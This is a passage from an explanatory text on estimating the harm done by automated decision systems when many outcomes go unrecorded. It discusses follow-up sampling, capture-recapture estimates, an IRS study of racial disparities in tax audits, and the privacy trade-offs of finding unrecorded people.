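In practice, a follow-up misses people too. Suppose interviewers reach 60% of the unharmed people in the sample but only 40% of the harmed people, perhaps because some people who lost a pension also lost their home. They would find 17 harmed people among 291, or 5.8%. The estimate for everyone would then be about 5.6%, hardly better than the 5.4% from the original records.

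The monitor can apply bounds to the 209 people whom interviewers didn't reach, which puts the overall harm rate between 4.4% and 25.3%, before allowing for sampling error. If interviewers had reached 450 of the 500 and found 39 harmed, the range would be 6.6% to 11.6%. It is therefore often better to spend the budget on reaching nearly everyone in a small sample than on contacting a large sample once.

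Reaching unrecorded people usually requires a different method from the one that already failed. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, a study of business surveys, warns that subsampling without changing how staff contact people may bring little benefit beyond lower costs. Someone who ignored two letters from a pension office will probably ignore a third, but might talk to a neighbour who works for a local charity.

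Follow-up also can't recover outcomes that never happened, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Monitors need a list of the people whose outcomes are missing to follow up with them, but some have only lists of people who were harmed, such as an agency's complaints and a charity's case files. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two such lists to estimate how many harmed people are on neither. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch have marks. If a fifth do, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

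If one list contains $n_1$ people, the other contains $n_2$ and $m$ people are on both, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the monitor's records contain the 270 known harms and a charity has helped 140 people whom the system harmed. If 54 people are on both lists, the estimated total is 270 × 140 / 54 = 700 harms, which is correct.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false for people, because those who complain to an agency also tend to find a charity. Suppose the charity reaches 30% of the 400 harmed people in the well-recorded group but only 10% of the 300 in the poorly recorded group. The charity would have 150 clients, about 75 of them also in the monitor's records, and the formula would give an estimate of 540 harmed people when the true number is 700.

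A charity that focuses on people the agency overlooks would cause the opposite error. If it reached 10% of the well-recorded group and 40% of the other group, it would have 160 clients, with 36 on both lists, and the estimate would be 1,200.

Calculating the total separately for each group can remove this error. With the first charity, the monitor would estimate 400 harms in the well-recorded group (240 × 120 / 72) and 300 in the other (30 × 30 / 3). But the second estimate depends on just three people who appear on both lists. If there had by chance been two, the estimate would have been 450, and with four it would have been 225. The estimate also still leaves out anyone who has no chance of appearing on either list.

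Linkage errors also affect the estimate, since the monitor has to recognise the same person on both lists. If spelling differences hid nine of the 54 matches in the original example, the estimate would rise from 700 to 840. False matches lower the estimate, and Kamat and Gutman include population size among the estimates that such matches can distort.

### Random audits of American taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has both of the main data gaps that a monitor of an automated system could face. It doesn't record taxpayers' race, and it learns that someone has underreported their taxes only if it audits them. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) addressed both gaps in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 ordinary audits that followed, and 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to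 2014.

The researchers first used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. The bounds that an existing method calculated from such probabilities were too wide to show whether Black taxpayers had higher or lower audit rates than others.

They narrowed the range by calculating the gap in two ways. One weights each taxpayer by the probability that they are Black. The other fits a straight line relating the audit rate to that probability and uses its slope. The same methods can be applied to the two invented lenders in the discussion of guessing race from names and addresses. For the lender with a true gap of 12 points, weighting gives 12 and the slope gives 22. For the lender with a true gap of 20 points, weighting gives 11 and the slope gives 20. The true gap is at one end of the range for each of these lenders, but it would lie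 between the ends for a lender that considered both neighbourhood and race.

This works only if two conditions hold. The IRS must audit Black taxpayers at least as often as other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. It must also audit people with higher estimated probabilities at least as often as people of the same race with lower ones. Elzayn and colleagues checked this with about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter registrations, which include race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall. These taxpayers may be unusual because they registered to vote and could be matched, but the results were similar after reweighting and in six other states.

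The researchers concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, in a population with an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers with low or moderate incomes. An automated program selected the returns for most audits of these claimants.

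The random audits showed what the IRS would have found on returns it had no particular reason to examine, which made it possible to test different ways of selecting claimants to audit. The table gives estimated audit rates with the total share of claimants audited held at about 1.45%.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
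| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The disparity reverses when audits aim to find all unpaid tax rather than just overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which leads to large reductions in credits. The claimants with the most unpaid tax were disproportionately not Black, and many had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. A monitor who looked only at ordinary audits would have seen many errors about children and might have concluded that the program was choosing the right people.

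Elzayn and colleagues also found signs that missing records made people look suspicious. The IRS uses birth certificates to help check who can claim a child, and certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack information about the father.

Changing the aim would make the same number of audits cost almost ten times as much, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers estimate that the extra unpaid tax detected would exceed the extra cost. The IRS commissioner later confirmed their findings and promised changes, according to CSSP, an advocacy group.

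The random audits cover only people who file a return, and they may miss some hidden income. They also burden about 14,000 taxpayers a year with a nearly line-by-line examination, whether or not anyone suspected them of anything.

### Why people may not want to be found

Some unrecorded people have good reasons to stay that way. An interviewer who asks about a stopped benefit may learn that the person cleans houses for cash, or that a relative in the same home has no immigration papers. If the authorities found out, they could demand that the person repay benefits, or deport the relative. Even without legal consequences, a file that identifies someone as homeless or mentally ill can stigmatize them.

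Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe similar risks from collecting data on characteristics such as race and sexuality in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. Leaving out the most dangerous question, about immigration status, may not be enough, because officials can sometimes infer the answer from a person's country of birth, language or contacts. Removing names may not be enough either, since other details can identify people.

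Institutions also find new uses for data. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials told the federal prison service to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Some prisoners may have benefited, but nobody had designed the data for that decision.

Fear of such uses can make the records worse. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the dating app Grindr, where far fewer users shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. If poorly recorded people responded to a monitoring programme by avoiding the agency, they would be even less likely to be recorded, and the measured harm rate could fall too.

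Gilman and Green (2018), in *The Surveillance Gap*, argue that people can have too much privacy. They describe undocumented immigrants, day labourers, homeless people and people with criminal convictions as living in a "surveillance gap", outside the records that connect others to services and legal protection. A day labourer without a payslip may be unable to prove that an employer withheld wages. When Virginia's governor tried to restore voting rights to people with convictions, his office couldn't find thousands of them, although the state had known where they were while they were in prison.

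Gilman and Green reject the conclusion that everyone should be recorded. They point out that counting people can draw them into harmful systems without changing those systems, and that some people protect themselves by staying unrecorded. They want people to have more control over when institutions can see them. Many European countries require residents to register their address with the local authority, which would make follow-up easier. But an error from Haryana's family database, which is also a comprehensive register, stopped Dhuli Chand's pension.

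Filling gaps with other existing records may widen them. Gilman and Green report that a US Census Bureau working group considered using administrative and commercial databases to find people the census tends to miss, but advised against it because racial disparities in those databases might make the undercount worse.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that missing data can hide harm, and note that gaps in American data on race obscured the impact of COVID-19 on Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. The harder problem is that the risks and benefits of collecting data fall on different people. A payslip helps the worker who holds it, even if no agency has a copy, but a record in a monitoring database mostly helps other people by improving an estimate, while the person it describes bears the risk that it will leak or be put to a new use.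 This is a strong reason to collect no more data than the estimate needs.

### Separate custody, sampling and community-held data

Keeping identifiable data away from the people who make decisions can reduce the risk. In the tax study, matching to voter records took place in a separate, restricted environment under the US Treasury's direction. Treasury economists handled the steps that needed names and gave the other researchers anonymised results, so the IRS didn't have to add a race field to anyone's tax file.

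Separate custody protects people from casual misuse, but it protects them less well from a new law or a court order. Andrus and Villeneuve note that government agencies increasingly request data from companies. Deleting the names after the analysis protects people better, but then no one can check the links later.

Separation can also stop help from reaching people. If an interviewer finds someone whose pension the system wrongly stopped, confidentiality may prevent the interviewer from telling the pension office. The interviewer can still explain how to appeal and ask the person for permission to report the case.

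Sampling puts fewer people at risk and, as Meng points out, protects privacy by randomly leaving most people out. In the example, following up 500 people gives a standard error of about 0.6 points and leaves 4,500 people alone. Contacting 1,000 would reduce the error only to 0.4 points, which may not justify approaching another 500 people. This protection is much weaker for small groups. If only 50 of the people affected speak a particular language, a monitor may have to contact nearly all of them to learn anything reliable about the group.

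A third option is to let the people concerned, or an organisation they trust, hold the data. Gilman and Green describe an app developed by a workers' centre in Jackson Heights, New York. Day labourers use it to log their hours and pay, photograph employers and work sites, and share the evidence for legal claims. They get some of the benefits of a record without having to register with an agency.

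But the app doesn't help people without reliable internet access, and the government might still obtain its data. Gilman and Green also cite a 2002 survey in which only 10% of day labourers in the New York area had turned to a workers' centre. A monitor who relied on such centres would still have incomplete information.

In Seattle, a coalition of shelters and tent camps opposed a plan for compulsory tracking of homeless people and threatened to move its residents into public parks. The city agreed to a voluntary database, and people no longer had to provide information to receive services. This was a gain for them, though it may have put some federal funding at risk. Because the database is voluntary, it could miss the people who most distrust the city, and weighting might not correct for that.

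Andrus and Villeneuve recommend giving affected communities a say in what data to collect and why, drawing on work on Indigenous data sovereignty (Indigenous peoples' control over data about themselves). They also point out that small studies and interviews can reveal unequal treatment without a large demographic database. Such studies can show how a system harms people, but usually not how often. The tax study needed millions of records to estimate a gap of about one percentage point.

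These approaches can work together. The follow-up estimate requires only the number of people reached and the number harmed. A trusted charity could interview the 500 people, keep their names and answers to itself, and give the monitor the two totals. Someone would still have to give the charity a contact list, and an independent reviewer might need to check a few cases, but the agency would not learn what any individual said.

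### What to disclose about missing people

Mengesha and colleagues identify one of the main problems in AI incident monitoring as treating missing data as if it meant no harm occurred. They use recorded harm as a lower limit on total harm, and they are only as confident in a conclusion as they are in its most uncertain component. In the example, the 270 recorded harms, if genuine, would be a minimum, and a precise count of decisions would not make up for a weak estimate of harm.

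A monitoring report that gives a harm rate should also give readers enough information to judge what the missing people could do to it:

- how many people the system affected and how many outcomes the monitor knows, in total and by group (5,000 of 10,000 in the example, but only 200 of 2,000 in the poorly recorded group)
- how many people have no group label, and which people had no chance of appearing in the data, such as those who never applied
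- the rate before and after any weighting, and the assumption that the weighting depends on
- the range without assumptions, any narrower range, and the evidence for the limit behind it
- how many people the monitor selected for follow-up, how many it reached and how it contacted them
- who holds the identifiable data, what else they may use it for and when they will delete it

Some of these figures could expose people if a group is very small, so the monitor may have to combine groups or publish a range. The total number of missing people will rarely identify anyone, and a monitor should publish it even without trying to find them.
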